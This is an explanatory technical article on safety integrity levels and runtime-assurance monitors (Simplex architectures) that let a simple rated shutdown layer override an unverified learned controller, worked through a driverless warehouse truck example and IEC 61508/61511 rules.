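# Safety integrity levels for monitors and shutdown systems around learned controllers

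## Integrity levels and the parts of a monitored system

A learned controller is a control component whose behaviour comes from training, such as a neural network that drives a vehicle. Engineers have no accepted way to verify one as thoroughly as they verify an emergency stop or a railway signal, so they often add a simpler monitor and a fallback. The monitor tracks the controller or the machine and determines when the fallback, either a fixed action or a simpler controller, should take over. This design is called runtime assurance, and it raises the question of whether the monitor can carry a recognised safety rating when the learned controller cannot.

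The ratings come from functional safety, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) describes as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. A light curtain that stops a press is functional safety, whereas a guard rail makes a machine safer without it. The basic standard is IEC 61508. Its first edition appeared between 1998 and 2000, and the current edition dates from 2010. Industry-specific versions include IEC 61511 for process plants, IEC 62061 for machinery and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. The vote on a third edition of IEC 61508 closes on 13 November 2026, according to its catalogue entry (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

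### The warehouse truck

In this example, a driverless truck carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk (the numbers are illustrative). Its learned driver, a neural network, turns camera images into steering commands and speed commands of up to 2 metres per second. A laser scanner at the front sweeps a beam horizontally just above the floor and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. A small safety controller uses these distances to monitor a zone extending 2.5 metres ahead of the truck. When anything enters the zone, the safety controller cuts power to the drive motor and to the magnet that holds the brake open, and springs close the brake.

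The depth of the zone is based on the stopping distance. At 2 metres per second, the truck covers 0.6 metres before braking if the chain takes 0.3 seconds to react. Braking at 1.5 metres per second squared takes another 1.33 metres (speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). The total is 1.93 metres, and the rest of the zone is margin for measurement error and worn brake pads. Real takeover rules are often subtler than a fixed zone, but a fixed zone is enough for now.

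In this truck, the scanner and the safety controller form the monitor, and braking to a standstill is the fallback. The shutdown layer is the whole chain from scanner to brake. A demand is an event that requires that chain to act, such as a worker stepping out of an aisle when the learned driver does not slow down. A stop for a drifting sheet of plastic wrap is a spurious trip.

IEC 61508 already has a category for each of these parts. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, distinguishes the equipment under control (the truck), its control system (the learned driver), and any safety-related systems that perform safety functions (the shutdown layer). Ladkin notes that the control system may or may not count as safety-related. If the designers keep every safety function out of the learned driver, it does not count as safety-related and needs no rating of its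 own, and they can treat the shutdown layer much as they would on a truck with a conventional controller.

The scope of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), includes non-AI safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and lists AI inside a safety function as a separate case. The report is informative only, as *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) points out, so nobody can claim compliance with it as they can with IEC 61508. On paper, then, a monitor around a learned controller can have a safety integrity level, but how much that rating is worth depends on what it covers.

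### What a SIL measures

A safety function is a defined action that prevents a defined hazard, and its description specifies both the action and the required safety integrity level. In IEC's example of a pressure vessel, a valve should open within 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, and the function should achieve safety integrity level 2 with a risk reduction of 150. The valve, time and pressure come from a hazard analysis, while the required level comes from a risk assessment. For the truck, the action would be to remove drive power and brake to a standstill within 2 metres when an object enters the zone ahead of the moving truck.

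A safety integrity level, or SIL, is one of four grades for how dependably a safety function must perform, with SIL 4 the most demanding. To find the required grade, engineers estimate how often the harm would occur without the function and compare this with the frequency they are prepared to tolerate. In IEC's example a machine without protection would kill someone about once in 10 years. A function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 stretches this to once in 800 years; the death, if it comes, is no less severe. A factor of 80 lies between 10 and 100, which is SIL 1. (A caption in the same slides puts it in the SIL 2 band, but their own table shows this to be a slip.)

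Each grade has a numerical limit, which takes one of two forms depending on how often demands occur. If there is at most one demand a year, the function works in low-demand mode, and the measure is the average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD). If demands are more frequent, the function works in high-demand mode, or in continuous mode if it acts all the time, and the measure is the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH).

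| SIL | PFD, low demand | Risk reduction at that PFD | PFH, high or continuous demand | The same PFH as one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

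Two measures are needed because the probability of failure per demand gives the accident rate only when demands are rare. If a function faces one demand in ten years and fails on one demand in 80, multiplying the two gives one accident in 800 years. If the truck's brake faces 500 demands a year, this multiplication no longer works, because a broken brake will probably face its next demand within a day. Nearly every dangerous failure of the chain then ends in a collision, so the collision rate depends on how often the chain fails, which PFH measures. The machinery standard, IEC 62061, is accordingly intended for high or continuous demand (IEC, 2021).

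The mode depends on how often the safety function is needed, not on how long the electronics run. An airbag computer runs whenever the car is on, but the airbag may fire once in the car's life or never. If the truck's learned driver kept its distance so well that nobody entered the zone more than once a year, the same scanner and brake would fall under the other column of the table. The choice of measure therefore depends on an assumption about the learned driver, the one component that nobody can verify.

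The truck's operator might, for example, tolerate one serious injury per truck in 1,000 years. If one collision in five causes a serious injury, the target for the chain is at most one dangerous failure in 200 years. For a truck that runs day and night, this is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, in the SIL 2 band.

The arithmetic is easy, but it starts from a tolerable frequency, which is a social judgement. IEC 61508 defines tolerable risk by the current values of society. Ladkin points out that more than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads when he wrote, yet people went on driving, so the roads were safe by the standard's definition. He doubts that this notion of tolerable risk makes much sense. Engineers have to work with it anyway, and a SIL is at most as well founded as the tolerable risk used to derive it.

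The grade applies to the whole function. The OPC Foundation, an industrial software body, reproduces the definition from the 2010 edition, with a note that a SIL is not a property of a system, subsystem, element or component. The phrase "SIL 2 system" means only that the system is potentially capable of supporting functions up to SIL 2. In *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity*, the automation company Omron reprints IEC guidance that software has no safety integrity level in isolation. The truck's SIL therefore belongs to the whole function, from the scanner's lens to the brake pads, and not to the program that checks the truck's zone.

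### Random and systematic failure

Two kinds of dangerous failure count against a SIL, and engineers deal with them in quite different ways.

Random hardware failures come from wear and decay, such as when a laser diode fades, a relay contact welds shut, or a brake spring cracks. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but manufacturers can measure failure rates across large numbers of similar parts, and engineers use these rates to calculate a PFD or PFH for the chain.

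Systematic failures result from how people specified, built or maintained the system. IEC's list of causes includes wrong specifications, forgotten safety functions, software errors, electromagnetic interference and maintenance mistakes. A software error is present in every truck of the series from the first day and appears whenever the conditions for it occur, so a second copy of the same program gives no protection against it. According to IEC, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, and the idea of the SIL arose because systematic failures are important in more complex systems.

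One often-cited piece of evidence for that importance is a study by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. As IEC reports the figures, the primary cause was in the specification in 44% of cases, changes after commissioning in 20%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation in 6%. The sample is small and includes only incidents, so it can't be used to calculate failure rates. But if nearly half of such incidents start with a wrong or missing requirement, a rating that covered only worn parts would leave out most of the causes.

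Omron's 2005 text explains that engineers can generally show by calculation that they have met a numerical target only for random hardware failures. They have to judge the precautions against systematic failures, such as those caused by a wrong requirement, qualitatively, based on how rigorously people worked. IEC 61508 calls for stricter methods of specification, design, review and testing at higher levels. Testers of a modest safety program may need to run every branch of the code at least once, and for a more demanding program they may also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

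An assessor rates each component's systematic capability, which is the highest safety integrity level (SIL) for which the assessor judges that its design process has kept out design errors. For the whole function to achieve a given SIL, its calculated likelihood of failure must be within the limit for that level, it must meet the minimum redundancy requirements, and every component in the chain must have a systematic capability of at least that level.

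This reasoning is slightly circular. A product has SIL 3 software because its makers followed the process for SIL 3 software, and the number in the table, one dangerous failure in more than a thousand years, then seems to cover the software too. Omron acknowledges the difficulty but defends the tables as a valuable framework for comparing levels of systematic integrity. That is a reasonable convention, but it is not a measurement. The PFH for the truck's chain is still calculated from parts such as diodes, relays and springs, and assessors add their opinion of people's working methods.

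### Why learned software fits badly

The opinion about working methods assumes software in which a requirement leads to a design, the design leads to identifiable lines of code, and reviewers can trace that code back to the requirement. The truck's zone check is an ideal case because it compares each measured distance with a limit, and a reviewer can point to the line that does so and test it with distances just above and just below the limit.

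The learned driver has no such path. Its requirement might be "do not drive into people", but no part of the network corresponds to that requirement. Myklebust and colleagues call this an indirect implementation of the specification, in which engineers choose the data and the training procedure, and the behaviour follows from them. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) goes further and treats the data as the specification. Since nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs, that specification is always incomplete. Safety then depends on the network behaving sensibly in between its examples, which it may not do. One system meant to tell bears from dogs had learned to look for snow in the background.

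Code coverage is useful evidence for ordinary programs but not for neural networks. The code that runs a network is mostly a short routine of multiplications and additions, and a handful of images may execute every line of it. Full coverage therefore provides no information about the millions of trained numbers on which the behaviour depends. Formal proof does not solve the problem either. According to the National Academies, it is unclear how to state the property that an image contains a car, and the methods that certify resistance to small, narrowly defined disturbances of the input do not scale to large networks. Verification therefore has to rely on testing.

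The problem with a learned network is that it lacks a design from which an engineer could work out, before the test, what the output should be and why. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), a trade-press article on a newer standard for AI in road vehicles, instead argues that ISO 26262 assumes software that gives the same output for the same input, and that machine learning breaks this assumption. This seems to misidentify the problem, since a network whose weights no longer change can meet that assumption as well as conventional software does.

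Existing standards also lack the steps that would replace such a design. Myklebust and colleagues list the phases that a learned component inside a safety function would add to the usual life cycle, including data preparation, training, monitoring for input drift, and decisions about retraining. They find that the functional safety standards do not cover these phases, though some methods from IEC 61508 may help. They expect learned components inside safety functions only in rare cases. The third edition of IEC 61508 will not change much. According to IEC's summary, the scope of part 1 will include a clarification on artificial intelligence, but the requirements accompanying the new material on AI, human factors and security stay within the hazard and risk analysis, with references to outside guidance.

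### Other scales

Road vehicles use the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A (lowest) to D (highest); a function marked QM has no safety rating. Machine builders who follow ISO 13849 use performance levels (PL) from a (lowest) to e (highest). These are also bands of PFH, and by failure rate alone PL d corresponds to SIL 2 and PL e to SIL 3. Aviation uses design assurance levels (DAL) from E (lowest) to A (highest), which depend on how severe the consequences of a failure would be.

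Attempts to convert between integrity levels from different standards give different answers. The software company itemis calls the common equation of ASIL D with SIL 3 a rough guide at best, because an ASIL also takes into account whether the driver could still control the situation, and because the target values and required methods differ. *Rationale*, a guide from the chip maker Microchip, suggests that a SIL 3 system might obtain a new certificate for ASIL C or B, or for DAL B. The SIL scale itself varies in length. *Safety integrity level*, a glossary entry from the safety scanner maker SICK, lists three levels because the machinery standard stops at SIL 3. A certificate from one industry can be useful evidence in another, but somebody has to redo the safety argument.

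### Capable and achieved

Suppliers sell scanners, safety controllers and brakes as "SIL 3 capable". Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, again with text from the IEC, explains that a subsystem's capability determines the highest level anyone can claim for a function that uses it, which is why some engineers prefer the term "claim limit". The function itself may achieve a lower level. The difference between the required SIL and the achieved systematic capability causes enough confusion that the IEC lists a clarification of it among the main changes in the third edition.

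Suppose the truck's builder buys only SIL 3 capable parts. The scanner has a PFH of 8 × 10⁻⁸, the safety controller 1 × 10⁻⁸ and the brake with its relays 6 × 10⁻⁸, all within the SIL 3 band. But any one of the parts can disable the function by failing, so the rates add up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is SIL 2. This meets the truck's target of 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, but it would not meet a SIL 3 requirement, even though every part is SIL 3 capable.

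Another of the IEC texts at Omron warns that a design made only of suitable parts may not meet its target, for example because someone has installed a part incorrectly. If a technician mounts the truck's scanner 40 centimetres too high, the beam passes over a worker who is lying on the floor. Every certificate stays valid, and the calculated PFH does not change because nothing has broken. The error can also be outside the shutdown layer. If a software update allows the learned driver to run at 3 metres per second, the truck now needs 3.9 metres to stop, but the zone is still 2.5 metres deep.

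## How a monitor takes control from a learned controller

The truck's 2.5-metre zone is about the simplest takeover rule possible, and it works for only one top speed and one braking rate. Under a more general rule, the monitor checks in every control cycle whether the fallback could still prevent an accident. Lui Sha of the University of Illinois built the Simplex architecture, the best-known form of runtime assurance, around this check. Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

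### One control cycle

Suppose the truck carries a heavy load on a damp floor and can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, instead of the 1.5 assumed earlier. The fallback is still full braking, and 0.3 seconds still pass before the brakes take hold. The truck is moving at 1.7 metres per second, a pallet is 2.2 metres ahead, and the computers run in 0.1-second cycles.

The learned driver proposes to speed up to 1.8 metres per second. The monitor uses its own sensors to estimate the truck's current speed and its distance from the pallet, then calculates that the proposal would leave the truck 2.03 metres from the pallet one cycle later. The truck needs 2.16 metres to stop from 1.8 metres per second, so the monitor rejects the proposal and brakes at once. At its current speed the truck needs only 1.96 metres, so it stops about a quarter of a metre short of the pallet.

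If the learned driver had proposed holding its speed, the monitor would have let the command through, because 2.03 metres is still enough to stop from 1.7 metres per second. One cycle later it would have rejected the same command. The monitor's decisions do not depend on how the network produced the command or whether it was a sensible way to drive.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to make the one-cycle prediction. The monitor can simulate the machine for one step, as in this example. If the machine's response is uncertain, the monitor can compute the set of states the machine might reach in that step. Or the designers can tighten the limit in advance by the most the state could change in one cycle, so the monitor only has to check the current state.

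### Safe and recoverable states

The safe set contains every state in which the machine breaks no safety limit. The recoverable set is smaller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines it as the safe states from which the fallback can keep the machine inside the recoverable set from then on. A truck half a metre from a pallet and moving towards it at 2 metres per second is in a safe state because it has touched nothing, but its brakes cannot prevent the collision. A monitor that switched to the fallback only at the edge of the safe set would switch at the moment of impact.

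In Phan and colleagues' formulation, *f(s, a)* is the state that follows when the machine takes action *a* in state *s*, and *β(s)* is the fallback's action in state *s*. The recoverable set *R* is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and in which *f(s, β(s))* is in *R* whenever *s* is. The monitor must switch to the fallback whenever *f(s, a)* would fall outside *R*. A machine that starts inside *R* never reaches an unsafe state, because both the actions the monitor admits and the fallback's actions keep it in *R*.

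That argument holds only under certain conditions. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects the machine only against faults in the untrusted controller, so the monitor and the fallback must run correctly. The function *f* must also describe the real machine, including how its brakes perform on a damp floor.

The recoverable set depends on the fallback, and some fallbacks can do little. One of Phan and colleagues' test cases is an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback can switch off the pump but cannot remove insulin already delivered. A patient whose blood sugar is still normal may already be outside the recoverable set, so the monitor has to reject an excessive dose before the pump delivers it.

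For a truck that brakes in a straight line, one formula gives the recoverable set. For machines with linear dynamics and linear limits, engineers can compute a fallback and its switching rule together by a standard method. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) notes that no such direct method exists for nonlinear machines, which has limited the use of Simplex.

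### The reaction-time budget

At its top speed of 2 metres per second, the loaded truck still travels 0.6 metres before the brakes take hold, but braking takes 2.0 metres instead of 1.33. The monitor must therefore act while the obstacle is at least 2.6 metres away. The 2.5-metre zone is 10 centimetres too short, so the truck would hit the obstacle at about 0.45 metres per second.

Slower detection lengthens the first part of the distance and leaves the second unchanged:

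| Total reaction time | Travel before braking | Braking distance | Monitor must act at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 0.6 m | 2.0 m | 2.6 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.0 m | 2.0 m | 3.0 m |
| 0.8 s | 1.6 m | 2.0 m | 3.6 m |
| 1.0 s | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 4.0 m |

The reaction time covers the whole shutdown layer. On the truck, the scanner might need 0.1 seconds to complete a sweep and report it, the safety controller 0.05 seconds, and the relays and brake springs 0.15 seconds. To avoid stops for drifting plastic wrap, an engineer could require two further sweeps to confirm each object. This would remove many spurious trips, but add 0.2 seconds and move the takeover point out to 3 metres. Lower speed helps more than faster electronics, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 1 metre per second, the truck needs only 0.8 metres to react and stop.

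These figures also assume that the obstacle stands still. The truck needs 2.3 seconds to stop from full speed, and a worker walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers almost 3.5 metres in that time. The truck would have to begin stopping when the worker is about 6 metres away to be at rest before they meet. The recoverable set therefore depends partly on how people are likely to move and can't be calculated from the brake's specifications alone.

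### Stop, switch, correct or restrict

The simplest intervention is to stop the machine, which works if it is safe at a standstill. An aircraft needs a second controller that can fly it, because it can't stop in flight. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the fallback in Auto GCAS, a system for avoiding collisions with the ground, as a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. A car's fallback controller may have to steer. The monitor in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) computes every position that the car and the vehicles around it could reach within a short time. If the car's possible positions overlap an obstacle or another vehicle's possible positions, a controller built to avoid collisions takes over.

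*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, adds a step before the switch. The monitor returns the violated limits to the learned layer and requests a new proposal, and it overrides only if the new one also fails the check. This is just as safe in theory, but the second attempt takes time. If it took 0.1 seconds on the truck, the monitor would have to take over 20 centimetres earlier.

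A monitor can also leave the learned controller in charge and change its command by the smallest amount that keeps the machine safe. Engineers often do this with a control barrier function, which is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. For the truck, it could be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. The monitor then limits how fast this margin may shrink, for example to no more than its current value per second.

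At a steady 2 metres per second, the margin shrinks by 2 metres every second, so the correction begins when the margin reaches 2 metres and the pallet is 4.6 metres away. The truck slows very gently at first. If it were still at full speed 3 metres from the pallet, the rule would require braking at 0.7 metres per second squared, rising to 0.87 at 2.6 metres. A plain switch would leave the learned controller in control until 2.6 metres and then brake as hard as possible, which is rougher on the load but interferes less often.

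The monitor must solve a small optimisation problem in every cycle to find the correction, and Mehmood and colleagues warn that the problem may have no solution. If worn brakes could slow the truck at only 0.8 metres per second squared, no command would satisfy its rule at 2.6 metres. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) adds that such filters can chatter, or switch on and off rapidly, and that designs that blend two controllers' commands are hard to certify. It recommends Simplex for computers with little spare capacity.

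Shielding comes from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. A shield either removes unsafe actions before the network chooses or replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. Phan and colleagues describe earlier work that derives shields from a formal safety specification. That work covers systems with a finite number of states and actions, so a machine with continuous speeds and positions first needs a simplified model.

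Shielding during training can also leave the network dependent on the shield. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pendulum and tested them from 1,000 starting positions, ending a run at the first unrecoverable action. Networks trained with every unrecoverable action replaced by the fallback's, and which learned from the replacement, failed in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. Networks penalized for each unrecoverable action during training completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps. Random recoverable replacements, which are closer to how some shields work, did no better than the fallback's. This was a single small task, but a plausible explanation is that a network never trained on the consequences of its errors learns little about avoiding them. In service, such a network would place almost constant demands on the monitor.

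### Neural Simplex and the way back

In the original Simplex, the fallback stayed in charge after a switch until somebody re-enabled the other controller. In a warehouse, this would mean calling a technician every time a worker stepped in front of a truck. Phan and colleagues therefore add a rule for returning control to the other controller. This rule has to be stricter than the takeover rule, or control would keep switching back and forth.

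In one simulated rover travelling at full speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. That distance allows 0.2 metres for braking, 0.2 metres of clearance and 0.01 metres for blind spots between sensors. The network regains control once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which rules out another takeover for the next four steps. The exact return distance does not affect safety, because the monitor keeps checking every action.

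The second change is that the network learns from its failures. While the fallback drives, the network continues to propose actions, which are not carried out. A training program simulates each one for a step and penalises those that would have been unrecoverable. The monitor intervened in 456 of 10,000 rover runs, which produced about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without its monitor from 1,000 starting points. After the updates, the number of runs with an unrecoverable proposal fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places throughout training and testing, so the network would probably do worse on an unfamiliar course. On the artificial pancreas, a deliberately undertrained network failed in all 1,000 runs before the updates and in none after 61 updates.

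These gains reduce how often the fallback has to act. The safety argument does not depend on them, because eight failures in 1,000 runs is far too many for a truck without a monitor.

### Black-Box Simplex

Mehmood and colleagues drop the requirement to verify the fallback in advance. The fallback may be another neural network, and it may be wrong. In each cycle, it receives the learned controller's command and extends it into a plan. On the truck, the plan might be to carry out the command for 0.1 seconds and then brake to a standstill. The monitor simulates the plan on a model of the machine. If the plan keeps the machine safe throughout and ends in a state that is safe indefinitely, the monitor stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the monitor continues with the last plan that passed.

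Safety then follows by induction. The machine starts with a safe stored plan, the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, and every command comes from the stored plan. A monitor that rejected every plan would be safe but useless, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, which shows that the monitor never intervenes if the learned controller's commands are always recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

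In simulation tests of the design, groups of F-16 aircraft flew towards the same point, with a fallback made from neural networks originally meant for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, below the 500-foot limit for a near-collision. With the monitor and a stricter limit of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, both versions were safe. The networks alone kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, while the monitored version kept them 1,600 feet apart, so the monitored aircraft stayed much closer to their intended routes.

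In the largest test, with 15 aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet, half a foot above the limit. That margin is enough if the monitor's model is the same as the simulated aircraft, as it appears to be here, but real aircraft would need a larger one to allow for wind and errors in the model. Computing time is also a concern. The laptop simulated a single aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it had to handle 15 in turn, it could simulate only about 7 seconds of flight in the 2 seconds between decisions, but the aircraft took nearly a minute to reach the middle at their starting speed. A check that ran out of time would not cause a collision, but the aircraft would then spend more of the flight on stored plans.

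With Black-Box Simplex, an assessor no longer needs evidence that the fallback is correct to give a safety rating. However, the monitor now includes a model of the machine and a simulator that must finish on time, which is far more software to assess than a comparison between two distances.

### Two domains on one chip

Sha originally aimed to let engineers try out new controllers safely on critical systems. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) likewise treat a neural network as untrusted software in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. Their preprint and its journal version (Nesti and colleagues, 2026) describe two working machines, a pendulum and a small rover.

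Each machine runs two separate software domains on a single processor chip. The rich domain runs the neural network under ordinary Linux. The safe domain contains the monitor and the fallback, and only it reads the monitor's sensors and drives the motors. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath both operating systems, divides the processor cores, memory and devices between the domains. The hardware section covers how far such isolation can be trusted. Accelerat makes the hypervisor, and three of the paper's authors declare roles and shares in the company.

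The pendulum is a rod that balances upright on the end of a rotating arm. Every 2 milliseconds the monitor checks whether the fallback can still restore balance. It combines the angles and speeds of the rod and arm into one index, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated set of states from which the fallback can recover. When the index reaches 1, the fallback takes over, and the network gets control back once the index has dropped below 0.1. The monitor also checks that the network has delivered a fresh command, and the fallback takes over if the command is late.

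The second check is necessary because the network may answer too late. Over 10,000 samples, the monitor never needed more than 0.4 microseconds to compute the index, but a complete exchange with the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The control period is 4 milliseconds, so the slowest answer arrived with about 0.02 milliseconds to spare, and 10,000 samples do not rule out a slower one.

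In the published trace, somebody pushes the pendulum, the network drives it towards instability, and the fallback restores the balance. However, the monitor checks only the current state and omits the step of the Simplex cycle that predicts the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the stability guarantee requires this prediction. They omitted it because time was short and their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious, and they never saw a failure from this cause. They also sampled the edge of the estimated set in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the fallback recovered from every state they sampled. This is good evidence for one pendulum in a laboratory, but the proof of stability is incomplete without the prediction.

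The rover is more like the warehouse truck. It drives along a corridor about 20 metres long, and its monitor uses a laser scanner that updates every 100 milliseconds. The monitor applies three zones around walls and obstacles. It limits the rover's speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second in the next. In the innermost zone, it stops the rover until a person confirms that it may continue. Nesti and colleagues set the zones by experiment because wheel slip on the corridor floor made the braking distance hard to calculate.

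In one test, the rover drove at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second and stopped in time. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scan. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor held the speed down near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a stop. No missed obstacles or spurious trips were recorded, but the side zones were deliberately smaller than the front one, because the corridor is only about 2 metres wide and larger zones would have stopped the rover repeatedly.

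## How the required rating is divided between controller and monitor

A risk analysis sets the required rating, such as the truck's SIL 2, before the designers decide which components will provide it. If the machine has a learned controller, they usually leave that controller unrated and place the whole requirement on the monitor and the rest of the shutdown layer.

### Whether the controller itself needs a SIL

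Braband and Schäbe (2020) explain in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that the hazard analysis used to derive a SIL treats the control system as a black box. The SIL depends on what happens when the box fails and on what else reduces the risk, so it doesn't matter whether the box contains relays, an ordinary program or a neural network. A nursing robot that carries patients would surely need a SIL, but an assistance system that a person can always override normally would not.

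If a learned component needs a SIL, its errors count toward the failures that the SIL permits. At SIL 1, a low-demand function may fail on up to one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe allocate half of that 0.1 to hardware and half to a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured number. They divide the classifier's 0.05 equally, with 0.025 for wrong classifications and 0.025 for the chance that the training samples misrepresent the two groups. Even this simple example works only because they assume that both groups are normally distributed. No comparably simple assumption would be justified for camera images, and at SIL 4 the total allowance is only 0.0001.

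They see two ways to avoid the calculation. The designers can show that the learned component's failures have no critical consequences, or they can add a simple conventional system with the necessary SIL that checks every dangerous decision and blocks dangerous reactions. The conventional system is then fully responsible for safety, as the scanner, safety controller and brake are on the truck.

### The usual split and its alternatives

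In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) conclude that designers who use a separate monitor may treat the learned component as not safety-related, or QM in automotive terms. They must then develop the monitor to the full SIL or ASIL that the risk analysis originally assigned to the learned component.

Morikawa and Matsubara compare this design with four others by adding up rough scores for development work, hardware cost, difficulty and work after retraining. Lower totals are better. The monitor scores 7, as does assessing the training process. Running three or more differently designed learned components in parallel scores 11. Measuring the component's error rate and relying on a long record of use score 5 each.

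The monitor is not the cheapest option on their scale, mainly because it needs extra hardware, but they call it the most applicable in practice. It is no harder to build than conventional safety equipment. By contrast, engineers have little experience using measured error rates as safety evidence, and a record of use is valid only if nobody retrains the network.

### What counts as independent

The controller can be left unrated only if it and the monitor are sufficiently independent, a requirement for which Morikawa and Matsubara cite clause 7.4.2.3 of IEC 61508-2. Engineers must look for common-cause failures, in which one event disables both components, and for cascading failures, in which a problem in one component spreads to the other. On the truck, a power supply shared by the learned driver and the safety controller could be a common cause. A cascading failure might begin when the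 learned driver's computer sends so much data over a shared cable that it delays the scanner's messages. Engineers list the ways each part can fail, trace the effects through the system and remove the underlying causes.

The process-industry standard, IEC 61511, has a more explicit test. Its first edition (IEC, 2003) required that if a safety system also performs other functions, all hardware and software that could harm a safety function must meet the highest SIL involved. A note defines adequate independence to mean that neither a failure of the other functions nor programming access to them can cause a dangerous failure of the safety function. Programming access matters here because engineers may replace a network's weights every few weeks. If the person who uploads new weights to the truck could also overwrite the size of the scanner's zone, the two programs would fail this test.

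If the monitor were not independent of the learned driver, the driver would itself have to meet SIL 2, which the monitor was meant to avoid. The two programs can therefore share a processor only if a reliable mechanism isolates them, such as the hypervisor in the pendulum and the rover.

The IEC rules allow the control system and the safety system to exchange operating information. The two systems may also share a device if its failure does not compromise the safety functions. Sharing is harder to justify when the device's failure would both create a demand on the safety system and prevent it from responding. For example, if the truck's learned driver and its safety controller use the same brake, a broken brake spring can leave the truck unable to stop when it must. IEC 61511 permits such sharing only after an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

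Components can also fail together without sharing any part. A cloud of dust in the warehouse may blind the learned driver's camera and the laser scanner at once. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend monitors as a way to reduce the trust needed in learned components. They also advise engineers not to assume that failures are independent, and to estimate the correlation from experimental data where they can.

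### How much credit an unrated controller can earn

An unrated controller can enter the risk calculation in two roles, each with its own limit. It can cause a dangerous situation, as when the learned driver steers towards a person, or prevent one, as when a worker steps out of an aisle and the learned driver brakes before the worker is inside the scanner's zone.

Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System*, a reprint of IEC guidance, summarises the conditions that clause 7.5.2.4 of IEC 61508-1 sets for a controller whose failures can place demands on the safety-related system. The designers must allow for a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour, or more than one failure in about 11 years. They must show that the controller achieves that rate, determine all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes, and keep it separate from the safety-related system.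 Clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511 sets the same lower limit on the rate designers may assume.

The floor of 10⁻⁵ dangerous errors per hour will seldom matter to the builder of a learned driver, because proving a rate that low would take decades of driving by a single truck. The builder can instead assume one dangerous error a week, about 6 × 10⁻³ per hour, and confirm this in a few months of trials. The shutdown layer must then handle a demand every week.

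IEC limited the risk reduction that can be claimed for the controller as a protector to a factor below 10. Anyone who claims more must build the control system to IEC 61511. IEC replaced this edition in 2016 but kept both limits. The consultancy Kenexis discusses the ceiling of 10, which is now in clause 9.3, in an episode of its functional safety podcast, along with a limit of two control-system items in any one accident scenario.

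IEC 61511 covers process plants, but a truck with a learned driver can illustrate the effect of the standard's cap on credit for the controller. Suppose workers step into the truck's path 5,000 times a year, and in trials the learned driver brakes correctly 9,999 times out of 10,000. Based on the trials, the builder would like to assume one demand on the shutdown layer every two years. Under the cap, the builder can credit the learned driver with reducing demands by a factor of slightly less than 10, so the builder has to plan for more than 500 demands a year.

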